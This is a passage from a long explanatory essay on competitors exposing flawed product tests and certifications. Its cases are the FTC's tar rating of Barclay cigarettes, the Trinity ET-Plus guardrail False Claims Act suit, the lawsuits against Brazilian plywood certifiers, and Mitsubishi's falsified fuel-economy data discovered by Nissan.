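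By December Reynolds expected Barclay to pass 1 per cent of the market, partly at the expense of Reynolds's own brands. Its staff also worried about the industry's reputation. One predicted in a note that an anti-tobacco campaigner would eventually accuse Barclay of misleading the public and blame the other companies for doing nothing. After Reynolds complained, the FTC began an informal investigation in June 1981, nine months after Reynolds's laboratory had identified the problem. Philip Morris also complained. The FTC still published an official tar rating of 1 mg for Barclay in December 1981, because its machine measured that amount.

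### The rivals' experiments

During its inquiry, the Commission asked the major companies for evidence and hired three outside experts to assess it. It ran no experiments of its own on Barclay, so the case against Barclay depended heavily on data from companies that were losing customers to the brand.

The most important data came from two ventilation studies, which Judge Gesell describes in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1983). Philip Morris hired an independent laboratory, the United States Testing Company, to run one of them. Volunteers puffed on several brands, first through a protective tip that kept their lips off the filter and then without it, while an instrument measured how much air diluted the smoke. Removing the tip reduced Barclay's ventilation by about a third but made almost no difference to the other brands. Reynolds ran a similar test on Barclay and a brand called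 Now, and found that Barclay's ventilation fell by almost half while Now's did not change.

Brown & Williamson objected that the comparison was unfair. The apparatus had to cover every cigarette's air holes to take its readings, which kept smokers from blocking them as they might in ordinary use, so only Barclay could lose ventilation in the test. The objection was a good one, and Gesell did not really dispute it. He answered that even if some smokers did block the holes on other brands, Barclay had an additional problem at the tip. That was enough to show that Barclay's rating was wrong, but the experiments could not confirm the other brands' ratings.

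Reynolds and Philip Morris gave Brown & Williamson their research on Barclay but resisted giving it other documents for the lawsuit. Gesell gave their scientific studies significant weight because independent experts had reviewed them and Brown & Williamson had most of the data, including videotapes of some tests. He largely disregarded their surveys of what consumers believed because he had reason to think the companies had released only selected parts. Brown & Williamson had not submitted the obvious reply, a ventilation study of its own.

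### Brown & Williamson's defence

Brown & Williamson argued instead that the machine was a poor guide to what smokers absorbed from any cigarette. Its consultant, Gio Gori, measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 800 smokers. Average cotinine levels differed by only 30 to 40 per cent among brands whose nicotine ratings differed by a factor of seven, because smokers of weak cigarettes compensated by smoking them harder. Gesell accepted that this raised serious questions about the ratings, but found that they were still of some use for comparing brands and that nobody had a practical replacement. Gori estimated that rating every brand his way would take a study of 40,000 people.

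Gori also compared Barclay with other 1 mg cigarettes in 288 smokers. Barclay smokers absorbed one and a half to two times as much nicotine as smokers of the other brands. He attributed this to a higher ratio of nicotine to tar in Barclay's smoke and calculated that both groups took in about the same amount of tar. Scientists disagreed about how to calculate such ratios, and the simpler explanation was that Barclay smokers were taking in more tar as well as more nicotine.

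The company had a separate theory to explain Barclay's strong taste, which was that air left the filter's grooves at five times the speed of the smoke and the two swirled together in the mouth. Its own files make this hard to believe. In December 1978 the filter's inventor, R. R. Johnson, wrote to senior colleagues that they seemed to have a cigarette with "low deliveries on machine smoking and much higher deliveries when people smoke it", and suggested that the grooves were collapsing. A planning draft of March 1980 proposed a contingency plan to make it harder for smokers to compensate for the low tar if criticism became excessive. The swirl theory appeared only late in 1980, after competitors had started to complain.

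Kozlowski and one of his co-authors were not neutral, since they had worked for the FTC on the case, and Brown & Williamson had objected to Kozlowski's appointment at the time. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the memo. The company had a stronger case about the exact mechanism. It produced evidence that lip pressure did not crush the grooves, and the Commission then relied on the theory that the lips lay across the openings. Gesell thought it unnecessary to establish the cause with certainty once the loss of ventilation was clear.

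### The rulings

On 25 June 1982 the Commission decided that its machine could not measure Barclay accurately. Brown & Williamson sued in Kentucky the same day and won an order that delayed publication until April 1983. On 13 April the Commission announced it was withdrawing the 1 mg rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 mg, a range that combined the three consultants' separate estimates. Even 7 mg was very low by market standards.

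Brown & Williamson kept advertising 1 mg of tar but changed the small print to cite "a recognized method" instead of the FTC's. The Commission sued in July, and in October Gesell ruled that the claim was deceptive even though it was literally true, because smokers would assume the number was official and compare it with other brands' numbers. He allowed the slogan "99% tar free", which was true by weight of any cigarette with about 5 mg of tar or less. Surveys suggested that people took the slogan as a general claim of low tar.

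The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of deception in 1985. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, Judge Bork rejected the company's argument that the Commission needed a consumer survey to prove deception. But he found Gesell's order too broad, because it would have stopped Brown & Williamson from advertising the results of a better test without the Commission's approval. The court sent the order back so that the company could advertise such results if it published enough information about competing brands for smokers to make a fair comparison.

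### The holes in everyone else's filters

The companies that complained also sold cigarettes with ventilated filters, and smokers blocked the holes in those too. In interviews that Kozlowski and others published in 1980, between 32 and 69 per cent of smokers reported doing this. A 1983 paper in Philip Morris's files suggests that the real share might be much higher, according to an extract in OxyRomandie's *Internal tobacco industry documents related to ventilated filters*. The smokers in that study denied covering the holes, but the researchers watched them do it in the last few puffs, when the cigarette was too short to hold any other way.

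The industry's scientists thought blocking was less common. David Townsend, who defended the FTC's test at the 1994 conference, said there that his side's experiment had found "infrequent hole blockage". In the same discussion, Kozlowski said his team had recently detected blocked holes on brands including Philip Morris's Marlboro Lights and Reynolds's Winston Lights. Townsend is almost certainly the D. E. Townsend named on one of the Reynolds memos on Barclay from September 1980.

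The companies had known for years that covering the holes raised a cigarette's ratings. In 1977 Lorillard asked the Commission to push cigarettes less deeply into the machine because the holder was covering some of the holes. Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by a member of the Commission's staff, records that seven companies commented. Only Lorillard supported the change, and none addressed whether it would match the way people actually smoked.

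After the Commission withdrew Barclay's rating in 1983, it asked whether it should also investigate smokers blocking the holes and puffing harder on other brands. Philip Morris, Reynolds and American Brands replied that such behaviour was not relevant to the test method. This is the clearest evidence that companies were selective about what they exposed, because Philip Morris and Reynolds had brought the Barclay complaint over a difference between how a smoker's mouth and the machine's holder behaved.

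The rival companies could defend treating Barclay differently from cigarettes with a ring of ventilation holes. Careful smokers can keep their lips and fingers off the holes, but smoking a Barclay normally means putting your lips over the ends of its grooves. The Commission promised only that two cigarettes with the same rating would give similar amounts of tar when smoked in the same way, and for almost everyone this was not true of Barclay. The companies also argued that allowing for smokers' habits would mean defining an average smoker, which the Commission had always refused to do.

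It is fair to say that the rivals exposed the one trick they did not share, the grooved filter. Their own cigarettes also earned low ratings by diluting the smoke with air that smokers could shut out or make up for, and when asked about this, the companies defended the test. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that Barclay's deception was greater than that of other ventilated cigarettes, but only in degree. The internal documents do not show that the rivals complained in order to protect their own filters. Lost sales and fear of a scandal are enough to explain the complaint, and neither gave the rivals a reason to question a test that suited them.

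Brown & Williamson was also selective. It argued that all tar figures were "soft", but only after its own came under attack. It proposed replacing them with four broad bands, which would probably have put Barclay back in the same category as the 1 mg brands.

### What became of the test

The Commission left the method unchanged. It had considered a new holder that would reproduce Barclay's loss of ventilation, but commenters did not agree on how to handle compensation in general. In 1986 Brown & Williamson modified the filter and the Commission allowed a tar rating of 3 mg. Barclay's market share fell from a peak of over 1.2 per cent in 1981 to less than 0.3 per cent in 1990.

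In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, mainly to save money, and the industry's Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory took over most of the work. Pillsbury supervised it and made unannounced visits. By July 2000 the FTC was warning smokers that they could take in more tar than a low rating indicated if they blocked the ventilation holes or took larger puffs. It withdrew its support for the test method in November 2008, citing compensation as the reason in a notice quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *Guidance Allowing 'FTC Method' Claims for Cigarettes Rescinded* (2008). Brown & Williamson had raised the same problem in court 25 years earlier.

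The ratings had guided smokers for four decades. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design had increased adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, and implicated filter ventilation (Song, Benowitz and colleagues, *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*, 2017). The European Union still caps tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide emissions, and ventilated filters remain a key way to meet the limits (*Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs*, 2025).

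## Guardrails and plywood: rivals who took their evidence to court

Reynolds and Philip Morris took their complaint about Barclay to a regulator that eventually agreed with them. A rival can also go to court, which matters most when the regulator disagrees or none is in charge. Joshua Harman, an American guardrail manufacturer, sued Trinity Industries in 2012 over an undisclosed change to a safety device and won a $663 million judgment, but lost all of it on appeal. A coalition of American plywood mills sued the private firms that certified Brazilian panels, and two of those firms gave up their Brazilian certificates without a trial.

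### One inch of steel

The blunt end of a steel guardrail can pierce a car that hits it head-on. Engineers first tried burying the ends, but the buried ends acted as ramps and rolled cars over. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (TTI) then designed a head that fits over the end of the rail. When a car strikes it, the head flattens the rail and pushes it aside, away from the car. The posts give way one after another, and the car slows to a stop. Trinity makes a version called the ET-Plus under an exclusive licence from Texas A&M.

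The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reimburses states for the guardrails they buy. At the time, it paid only for devices it had accepted, normally after the crash tests set out in Report 350. The ET-Plus needed only one new test, according to the institute's *ET Plus Development History* (2014). TTI ran a 4,400-pound pickup truck into the end of the rail at 62 miles an hour. An earlier model that squeezed the rail in the same way had already been through a full set of tests, so the agency accepted the ET-Plus in January 2000.

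The rail enters the head between guide channels, which were originally five inches wide. TTI's engineers thought this was wider than the rail needed. According to Judge Patrick Higginbotham of the federal appeals court in *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al* (2017), Trinity narrowed the channels to four inches in 2005 and made related changes to how it built the head. TTI was then adapting the ET-Plus to taller guardrails because more people were driving sport utility vehicles, and it crash-tested the taller system that May. Its report, which Trinity forwarded to the FHWA, covered the new height but omitted the narrower channels. The agency approved the system in September. Trinity later said that it had sent TTI a drawing of the new head and that TTI had left it out of the report by mistake. TTI agreed, but Harman never found a copy of the drawing.

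An inch could matter because the head works only while the rail keeps moving through it. Harman believed the new dimensions made the rail jam, a fault he called "throat lock". Hitting a jammed head is much closer to hitting the blunt end the device was supposed to replace. TTI's engineers considered the narrower channel an improvement, and one of them, Dr Bligh, testified that he had no doubt about it.

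### What Harman found

Harman had been Trinity's customer, installing its products in the eastern United States. He then became its competitor, making his own heads through two companies he owned with his brother. Trinity sued him over patents in 2011. His companies failed, and he traveled the country looking for guardrail accidents. He acquired between six and eight ET-Plus heads and found five design changes, the most important of which was the narrower channel.

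Anyone with a tape measure could have found the missing inch, but only someone who had made guardrail heads, such as a rival, was likely to measure it. Harman had strong evidence that Trinity had changed the product, but his evidence that the change was killing people was much weaker, because someone who goes looking for accidents will mostly find the ones in which a guardrail did badly. A handful of heads also couldn't show whether the old design would have done better in the same crashes.

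In January 2012 Harman took his guardrail heads and a long slide presentation to the FHWA, where an official, Nicholas Artimovich, measured and photographed the heads. The agency questioned Trinity the next month. Trinity admitted that the report had omitted the change, but said the head in the May 2005 test already had the narrower channels. Artimovich later reviewed the video of the test and agreed. Meanwhile, when states asked, the FHWA told them it would still pay for the ET-Plus. Trinity sued Harman twice for defamation over his campaign and later dropped both suits.

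### Suing on the government's behalf

Harman turned to the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to get federal money must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, known as a relator, can sue in the government's name and keep a share of what the suit recovers, even if he lost nothing himself. The relator files under seal while the government decides whether to take part, and may go on alone if it declines. The relator's share also gives a company a reason to expose a cheating rival, which it would normally do at its own expense while all its honest competitors benefited.

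A relator must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement or followed a fraudulent course of conduct, and that the falsehood was material and caused the government to pay. A falsehood is material if it could influence the decision to pay. Harman argued that Trinity had certified altered heads as compliant with Report 350, and that every state that claimed reimbursement for one had therefore unknowingly made a false claim.

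Harman filed his lawsuit on 6 March 2012, and ten months later the government declined to join it. On 17 June 2014, a month before the trial, the FHWA said in a memorandum that the ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since September 2005. The Justice Department sent Harman's lawyers a copy and said it should remove any need for officials to testify.

The judge stopped the first trial after four days because of both sides' conduct. In October the appeals court refused Trinity's request to intervene but warned that the memorandum seemed to settle the question of eligibility. The second trial went ahead in Marshall, Texas, and after six days the jury found for Harman.

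The jury put the government's loss at $175 million. Harman's expert had taken the $218 million that the government had reimbursed for ET-Plus units between March 2006 and the end of 2013 and subtracted $43 million, their value as scrap metal. He offered no opinion on whether the units were really worth so little, since Harman's lawyers had told him to make that assumption. In June 2015 the judge trebled the loss to $525 million and added penalties of $8,250 for each of 16,771 false claims, which makes about $663 million. (The appeals court's opinion prints the trebled figure as $575 million, which does not fit the total.)

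Harman's most quotable evidence was a 2004 email in which a Trinity vice-president estimated that narrower channels would save $2 a unit, or $50,000 a year, and wrote, "I'm feeling that we could make this change with no announcement." The email shows that somebody had considered keeping quiet, but it is poor evidence of greed, because the saving was less than a tenth of one per cent of Trinity's gross profit and the vice-president predicted a better product in the same email. Trinity had also made the change conditional on TTI's agreement. The president of Trinity's highway division conceded at the trial that the company should have presented the change to the FHWA and had "mistakenly" failed to do so.

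His lawyers also told the jury repeatedly that Trinity had hidden five failed crash tests. Those tests were of an experimental guardrail with an end that curved away from the road. Trinity never sold that design or submitted it for approval. The trial judge excluded the tests from the first trial but admitted them in the second, and the appeals court later held that they were irrelevant to the case.

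### The retests and the reversal

The verdict alarmed the states, and the FHWA ordered new crash tests while Trinity suspended sales. Between December 2014 and January 2015, the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio ran eight tests, four at each guardrail height. FHWA's *Retesting of the ET-Plus* reports that the institute, the agency and an outside expert, Clay Gabler, separately concluded that the device met the Report 350 criteria at both heights. A task force of American and foreign transport experts examined more than 1,000 roadside heads and concluded that the tested ones were representative. That check mattered because a maker under suspicion could have supplied unusually good samples.

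In September 2017 the appeals court overturned the judgment. It relied on *Escobar*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision, which held that if the government knows a supplier has broken a requirement and still pays in full, this is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. The FHWA knew about the narrower channels by June 2014, largely because Harman had told it, and kept paying. Higginbotham wrote that even if Trinity had deliberately withheld information, the only relevant question was what the agency knew, from whatever source.

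Under this rule, the more thoroughly a rival informs the certifier, the weaker its own lawsuit becomes if the certifier then does nothing. The court defended the rule on the grounds that the Act protects the government from fraud, and that a jury of seven should not override an agency that has examined the evidence and denies it was defrauded.

The court also doubted that Harman had proved a false statement or a guilty mind, though it did not decide either point. Report 350 left the decision to retest a modified device to "good engineering judgment." Trinity could reasonably have read this to mean that it did not have to report a change its engineers thought minor.

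### A sound product or a defensive agency?

The simplest reading is that the ET-Plus was sound. It passed every retest, and the 2005 video had already shown a four-inch head passing. Eleven states supported Trinity on appeal, including some that had suspended the ET-Plus after the verdict. Harman had filed similar suits under the laws of nine states, and eight of those states declined to join.

Harman also had a great deal to gain. A February 2014 prospectus for investors in his business described a recall of about a million Trinity heads as a billion-dollar opportunity. Trinity's lawyers wanted to tell the jury that installers had put his own unapproved heads on Virginia's roads with falsified paperwork, but the trial judge excluded this. According to the appeals court, the product he planned to sell shared at least three of the supposed defects he complained about. This damages his credibility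 as an accuser but does not affect whether Trinity's rail jams.

The FHWA may have been defending its own decision. It reaffirmed the approval before it had any independent tests, relying on a 2005 test by the device's designers. Withdrawing the approval would have meant admitting that it had paid for a dangerous product for nine years. The appeals court found no sign of such a motive and argued that an agency has every reason to reject a device that could kill people. But an agency also finds it harder to admit a mistake when more lives are at stake.

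The retests have limits too. Engineer Dean Sicking alleged that they had avoided the worst-case conditions, and the FHWA's first task force also examined this claim. Report 350 prescribes particular vehicles, speeds and angles, but real crashes vary more. A second task force studied accident records. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it advised against further Report 350 tests of such devices but called for research into cars that strike them with a corner or side.

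The tests are good evidence that the four-inch head met the standard, but they could not establish whether it did worse on the road than the five-inch head. Harman was right about the omission, which the FHWA apparently had not noticed in the six years before he measured the heads. The agency took the general point seriously. ENR's *Court judgment tests fail to quell guardrail controversy* reports that in May 2015 the FHWA began to require crash tests of modified devices, even those it had judged safe under older guidelines.

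The False Claims Act has worked better for rivals when the government agreed with them. Moldex-Metric, a family-owned business, accused its much larger competitor 3M of supplying defective earplugs to the US military, and the government settled the case in 2018. In 2017, the drug company Sanofi's complaint about rebates on a competing product, the EpiPen, led to a $465 million settlement with Mylan. Mylan had earlier been the accuser in the generic drug scandal. The EpiPen case concerned prices, not a certification test. Both examples come from *Department of Justice Values Competitors Who Blow The Whistle* (2018), an article that recommends this method and was written by the law firm that represented Sanofi.

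### A stamp on a sheet of plywood

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary standard for plywood, PS 1, but no federal agency enforces it or approves plywood for American houses. Building codes across the country require structural panels to meet the standard and carry the stamp of an approved agency. These agencies are private firms that test a mill's panels, license it to use their stamp and inspect it afterwards. Two American agencies, PFS-TECO and Timber Products Inspection (TPI), had certified more than 30 mills in southern Brazil. Accreditors, in turn, vouch for the agencies.

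American mills saw the growing imports of Brazilian plywood as a threat to their business. Companies that made plywood from the same species, loblolly and slash pine, also doubted that the Brazilian wood could consistently meet the standard. These pines are native to the American South but grow much faster in southern Brazil, and fast-grown trees contain more juvenile wood, which is less dense and bends more easily.

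The mills' trade association, the APA, tested the panels itself in 2017 and 2018 and published the results in June 2018. A certifier and two outside laboratories later tested them too. The failure rates below come from the mills' own court filing, the U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022).

| Tests | Tester | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
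| 2017–18 | APA, the mills' trade association | 100% |
| Autumn 2018 | TPI, one of the certifiers | 100% |
| Summer 2019 | Clemson University, for the mills | 75% |
| Spring 2021 | Blackwater, a commercial laboratory, for the mills | 50% |

TPI's result is the most damaging, since a certifier has no incentive to fail its own clients' panels. The tests used different methods, so the figures do not show that the plywood improved over time. The APA and Clemson bent panels and measured their stiffness, while Blackwater put 100 samples under an even load and measured how far they sagged. Clemson's tests covered nine mills, only two of which held PFS-TECO certificates.

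### The certifiers' defence

PFS-TECO said in 2019 that it had more than 15 years of data showing that its clients' plywood could meet the standard. It also objected that PS 1 did not allow the coalition's method to replace the uniform load test, according to Panel World's *Certification Comes Under Fire*. The objection was reasonable, and the mills answered it with Blackwater's uniform load tests, in which half the samples still failed. TPI called the allegations "absolutely false".

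Judge Roy Altman set out the rest of PFS-TECO's case in an order of March 2022, *U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition v. PFS Corporation*. An expert for PFS-TECO criticised Clemson for using a newly built apparatus without adequate calibration, in a laboratory with no experience of the method. The mills' expert thought Clemson had done the tests properly. PFS-TECO also pointed out that the APA competed with it for certification work. The APA therefore had two reasons to discredit the stamps, because its members also competed with the Brazilian mills.

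PFS-TECO argued in its defense that the standard allowed certifiers to grant interim approvals, send subcontractors to the mills and let the mills choose which panels to submit for testing. A mill that chose its own panels could submit its best ones and would have little need to switch samples.

In 2017 PFS-TECO's staff emailed about panels so poor that a person could pull the veneers apart by hand. In January 2018 an employee wrote that TPI would do anything for a new client, "including giving stamps before doing a single test". If this was true, PFS-TECO knew about the problem 20 months before the mills sued. That July both certifiers were sending out letters defending Brazilian plywood. PFS-TECO also certified plywood in Brazil, so it had little to gain from a scandal about stamps there.

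### Ten mills against three firms

Ten American companies sued PFS-TECO, TPI and the accreditor International Accreditation Service for $150 million in September 2019, according to *U.S. plywood producers sue Brazilian certifying agencies* (2019). They alleged false advertising under the Lanham Act, as Mylan had done without success. Unlike Mylan, the mills had bought and tested the products in dispute, so they could say the stamps were false.

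A Lanham Act plaintiff must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it could deceive buyers, that it affected what they bought, that it involved interstate commerce and that it injured the plaintiff. The mills could show deception and an effect on purchases fairly easily, because courts presume deception if a statement is literally false, and builders need the stamp to satisfy the codes. Injury was harder to prove. One of the mills' experts used a statistical model of plywood prices to estimate their losses in 2018 and 2019 at $103.3 million, while PFS-TECO's economist found no evidence that Brazilian imports had lowered prices. Harman didn't have to prove that he had been injured himself, because his claim was for the government's loss.

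Altman refused the mills' request to order the certifiers to revoke the certificates while the case continued, as FEA's *U.S. District Judge Denies U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition Lawsuit* reports. In March 2021 he let the false advertising claims proceed, ruling that the mills could sue a certifier both for its own false statements and for contributing to those of the Brazilian mills (Tushnet 2021, *Lexmark allows direct and contributory false advertising claims against certifier*). A year later he rejected PFS-TECO's arguments for ending the case, including its claim that a stamp was not advertising. He had not found that the panels were substandard, since a judge at that stage must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs.

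No jury decided the question. International Accreditation Service and TPI settled, and TPI agreed to revoke the certificates of more than 20 Brazilian mills from the end of August 2021. PFS-TECO agreed to an injunction shortly before its trial. The *Permanent Injunction & Entry of Stipulated Final Judgment* (2022), which both sides had asked the court to approve, required it to revoke its certificates in southern Brazil and barred it from issuing more anywhere in the country until it could show that its system worked.

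PFS-TECO also had to supply documents and witnesses for the mills' future lawsuits over certification. It had to push for a new oversight body that could inspect mills without warning and check panels in ports and shops. Structural lumber already had such a body, and Altman expressly found that plywood needed one too, although PFS-TECO had waived findings of fact on everything else.

### The next certifier

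Within three weeks of the injunction, a New York firm called Forestwood Industries was certifying 17 Brazilian mills, according to Insurance Journal's *After Federal Court Bans Brazilian Plywood Certifier, Another Appears* (2022). The coalition sued Forestwood and its accreditor, A2LA. It said that Forestwood's affiliated laboratory was accredited for fewer than half of the necessary tests, and had been accredited for less than two months when the coalition discovered that Forestwood had approved more than 100 products. Each product required tests on 40 to 80 panels. The coalition concluded that Forestwood had relied on the discredited certifiers' old results.

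The argument from dates and paperwork was strong, but it did not persuade the court to act quickly. In January 2023 a magistrate judge refused a restraining order and called the accusations "mere speculation", according to Law360's *U.S. Structural Plywood Integrity Coalition et al v. Forestwood Industries, Inc*. A2LA settled on 2 September 2025, on the eve of trial. By then Forestwood had lost its ability to certify panels, regained it, lost it again and reportedly stopped trying, according to Fastmarkets' *The Southern Pine plywood flat price streak is one for the record books*. Law360 lists no judgment against Forestwood itself.

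The two campaigns suggest that a private certifier is an easier target than a manufacturer whose certifier defends it. Harman's case failed because the FHWA's opinion of the ET-Plus outweighed his. The plywood mills faced no such agency, and when PFS-TECO hinted that the standard's committee should settle the dispute, Altman disagreed. By suing two American certifiers, the mills could also challenge the certification of more than 30 factories abroad. But a factory that loses one private certifier's stamp can look for another, whereas Trinity had no alternative to the FHWA.

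Action against a certifier also hurts all its clients, whatever the quality of their panels. Half of Blackwater's samples had passed, yet every PFS-TECO client in southern Brazil lost its certificate. The American mills benefited whether or not the excluded panels met the standard. Fastmarkets reports that after Forestwood's troubles only two mid-sized Brazilian mills could still supply PS 1 panels, and quotes an American seller who said the shortage let his company "move the pole to some different fishing holes and hold our levels".

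## Nissan's discovery of Mitsubishi Motors' false fuel economy data, 2015 to 2018

Nissan was still Mitsubishi Motors' customer when it questioned the company's fuel economy figures, unlike Joshua Harman, who was no longer Trinity's customer when he accused it. Nissan bought minicars from Mitsubishi and sold them under its own name. In November 2015 it measured their fuel economy and got figures that did not match the ones Mitsubishi had declared. Nissan asked Mitsubishi to check the figures instead of suing, and on 20 April 2016 Mitsubishi admitted that it had falsified fuel economy test data for 625,000 cars.

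### One car, two brands

Minicars are very small Japanese cars with tiny engines, and their main attraction is low fuel use. Nissan was weak in this market and had bought minicars from Mitsubishi since 2005. *Study of the Fraud Reporting Case of Fuel Consumption in Mitsubishi Motors Co.* (Higuchi, 2020) cites press accounts that Nissan considered making its own but doubted it could do so profitably. Mitsubishi sold too few minicars to recover the cost of its equipment. In June 2011 the two companies set up a joint venture, NMKV, in which each held half the shares.

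Nissan and Mitsubishi split the cost of development, but Mitsubishi designed the cars, built them at its Mizushima factory and ran the tests needed for approval. From June 2013 Mitsubishi sold them as the eK Wagon and eK Space, and Nissan sold them as the Dayz and Dayz Roox. By the end of March 2016 Mitsubishi had sold 157,000 under its own name and supplied 468,000, about three-quarters of the total, to Nissan, according to the company statement reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Mitsubishi (MMC) MiniCar MPG Cheating* (2016).

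### How a car's drag becomes a fuel figure

In the official test, a car runs indoors on rollers while instruments measure how much fuel it burns. If the rollers turned too easily, any car would look economical, so the laboratory sets them to resist the wheels as strongly as the road and the air would. Engineers call this force running resistance, and it has two parts:

running resistance = (rolling coefficient × weight) + (air coefficient × frontal area × speed²)

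The first part comes mainly from the tyres and is the same at every speed. The second is air drag, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

To measure running resistance, a driver takes the car to a test track, speeds up, puts it in neutral and lets it coast. The faster it slows, the greater the force holding it back, because force equals mass times deceleration. Japanese rules required measurements at eight speeds from 20 to 90 km/h. For each speed, the tester timed how long the car took to slow from 5 km/h above it to 5 km/h below it, at least three times in each direction. A curve fitted to the results and corrected for the weather gave the setting for the rollers.

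Suppose a 900-kilogram car takes 12.5 seconds to slow from 65 to 55 km/h. It loses 2.78 metres per second, so its deceleration is 0.222 metres per second squared and the force slowing it is 200 newtons. If the maker records 15.6 seconds instead, the calculated force is 160 newtons, which is 20 per cent too low.

Suppose the car really uses 4 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, or 25 km per litre. Suppose also that half of this fuel goes on overcoming running resistance, and the rest on things such as idling and speeding up after a stop. Understating the resistance by 20 per cent cuts the measured fuel use by 0.4 litres, to 3.6 litres. The official figure then rises to 27.8 km per litre, 11 per cent above the car's real fuel economy.

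The carmaker measured running resistance on its own track. A government agency then ran the fuel test on rollers, as the transport ministry's overview of the scandal shows. Because the agency took the roller setting from the company, it could run the test correctly and still get a false result. Mitsubishi therefore did not have to switch the car or interfere with the official test.

### What Nissan measured

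Mitsubishi's vice-president, Ryugo Nakao, gave the following dates at the press conference on 20 April 2016, and Miyamoto (2016) published his answers in *Mitsubishi Motors*. In August 2015 Nissan and Mitsubishi decided that Nissan would develop the next generation of minicars. In November Nissan measured the fuel economy of the current ones as a baseline and found that its results differed from the declared values. A joint investigation began in February 2016, and Mitsubishi's president, Tetsuro Aikawa, learned of the falsification on 13 April. The public learned of it a week later, about five months after Nissan's measurements.

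Mitsubishi mentioned only "deviations" in its statement and did not give their size. Higuchi describes the gap as large. On the day of the admission, Mitsubishi estimated that it had overstated fuel economy by about 5 or 10 per cent (Kageyama, 2016, *Japan's Mitsubishi Motors finds falsified fuel mileage tests*). Government tests later found an average overstatement of about 11 per cent, so Nissan's engineers had probably seen a similar gap.

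Nissan also knew where the fault might be, since it specifically asked Mitsubishi to review the running resistance. A private motorist will blame poor mileage on the traffic or the weather, but a carmaker has its own track and rollers and can measure resistance separately from fuel consumption. It can then tell whether the engine or the roller setting is causing a discrepancy.

Nissan also had a practical reason to care about the answer. The new Dayz would have to beat the old car's declared fuel economy. If that figure was false, an honestly tested new Dayz could have looked worse than the model it replaced.

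### The wrong test for 25 years

Mitsubishi appointed four outsiders to investigate: three lawyers, one of them a former senior prosecutor, and Takehisa Yaegashi, who had led hybrid development at Toyota. They interviewed 154 people in about three months. In their August 2016 summary, they reported that Mitsubishi had been using the wrong coasting test on nearly all its Japanese models since at least December 1991.

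In Mitsubishi's version, which it called high-speed coasting, the driver let the car slow from 150 km/h to 10 km/h in a single run while an instrument recorded the speed every second. Mitsubishi already ran this test during development, so using it again saved a lot of work. The official method needed many separate runs in light wind. Mitsubishi's track had a wall along only one side, so the wind was often acceptable in one direction and too strong in the other.

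The official form required a coasting time at each of the eight speeds, which the high-speed test did not produce. Engineers therefore used the resistance to calculate the times that the official method would have given. From 1992 they had a computer program for this. They also picked a date with suitable weather and wrote it on the form. Higuchi reports that four models were tested properly, because the engineers responsible had worked on export cars and did not know about the shortcut. The certification staff did not notice that the data for these models was genuine, so they put it through the program too.

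The paperwork was plainly fraudulent, but this probably had little effect on the fuel figures. Mitsubishi compared the two methods in 2001 and found that the results differed by at most 2.3 per cent, according to a company release of 26 April 2016. Higuchi, relying on the investigators' report, says only that the difference was within 5 per cent. A manager who had intended to correct the practice if the difference was large decided to leave it unchanged. Newer employees started out using the high-speed test, and many told the investigators they had never heard of the other one.

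### Lowering the numbers

The large overstatements came from another practice, which the investigators traced to 2005 or earlier. When a car's measured resistance was too high to meet its fuel economy target, engineers in the performance testing department used a lower value.

For the first jointly developed eK Wagon, managers raised the target five times in two years, from 26.4 to 29.2 km per litre, to keep up with competitors. In July 2012 they heard that Suzuki's next Wagon R would reach 28.8, and Nissan proposed a target of 29.0. The testing department replied that it had no further improvements that could be ready in time, but managers raised the target anyway. In December, with about a month of development left, they raised it to 29.2 after learning that Daihatsu's Move had reached 29.0. Mitsubishi Motors' *Regarding the Report to MLIT Concerning Improper Conduct in Fuel Consumption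 Testing* says that the staff involved felt the targets requested by managers and executives were "absolute".

The engineers had calculated that they needed a rolling coefficient of 0.0055 to reach even 29.0. A run in Japan in October 2012 gave 0.0069. They then tested the car in Thailand, where the heat raises the pressure in the tyres and lowers their drag, and got 0.0059. Testing there was legal, though Higuchi thinks it ethically dubious for a car meant for Japan. They then kept only the lower readings, which brought the coefficient down to 0.0052. The first false value submitted was 0.0055, because one of the engineers sent the certification staff that figure by mistake and noticed only after the application had gone in.

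Engineers did not take new measurements for later versions. For the 2015 eK Wagon, they redrew the old curve lower without any technical basis. For the 2015 eK Space with two-wheel drive, they subtracted 0.0007 from the result, and they reused that value for the 2016 eK Wagon. The four-wheel-drive version of the first eK Wagon had never had a coasting test, because the company had saved money by not building a prototype. An engineer instead added 0.0020 to the two-wheel-drive value.

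The table shows the coefficients alongside the results of the government's own tests, which the transport ministry published in June 2016. All five versions have two-wheel drive, and the eK Wagons are the ones Mitsubishi designed for the best mileage. Where the government tested two cars with the same declared figure, the table gives the lower result.

| Version (Nissan's name in brackets) | Rolling coefficient | Declared, km per litre | Government test, km per litre | Shortfall |
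|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 eK Wagon (Dayz) | 0.0055 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 7.2% |
| 2015 eK Wagon (Dayz) | 0.0049 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 11.7% |
| 2016 eK Wagon (Dayz) | 0.0042 | 30.4 | 26.1 | 14.1% |
| 2014 eK Space (Dayz Roox) | 0.0052 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 14.2% |
| 2015 eK Space (Dayz Roox) | 0.0042 | 26.2 | 22.3 | 14.9% |

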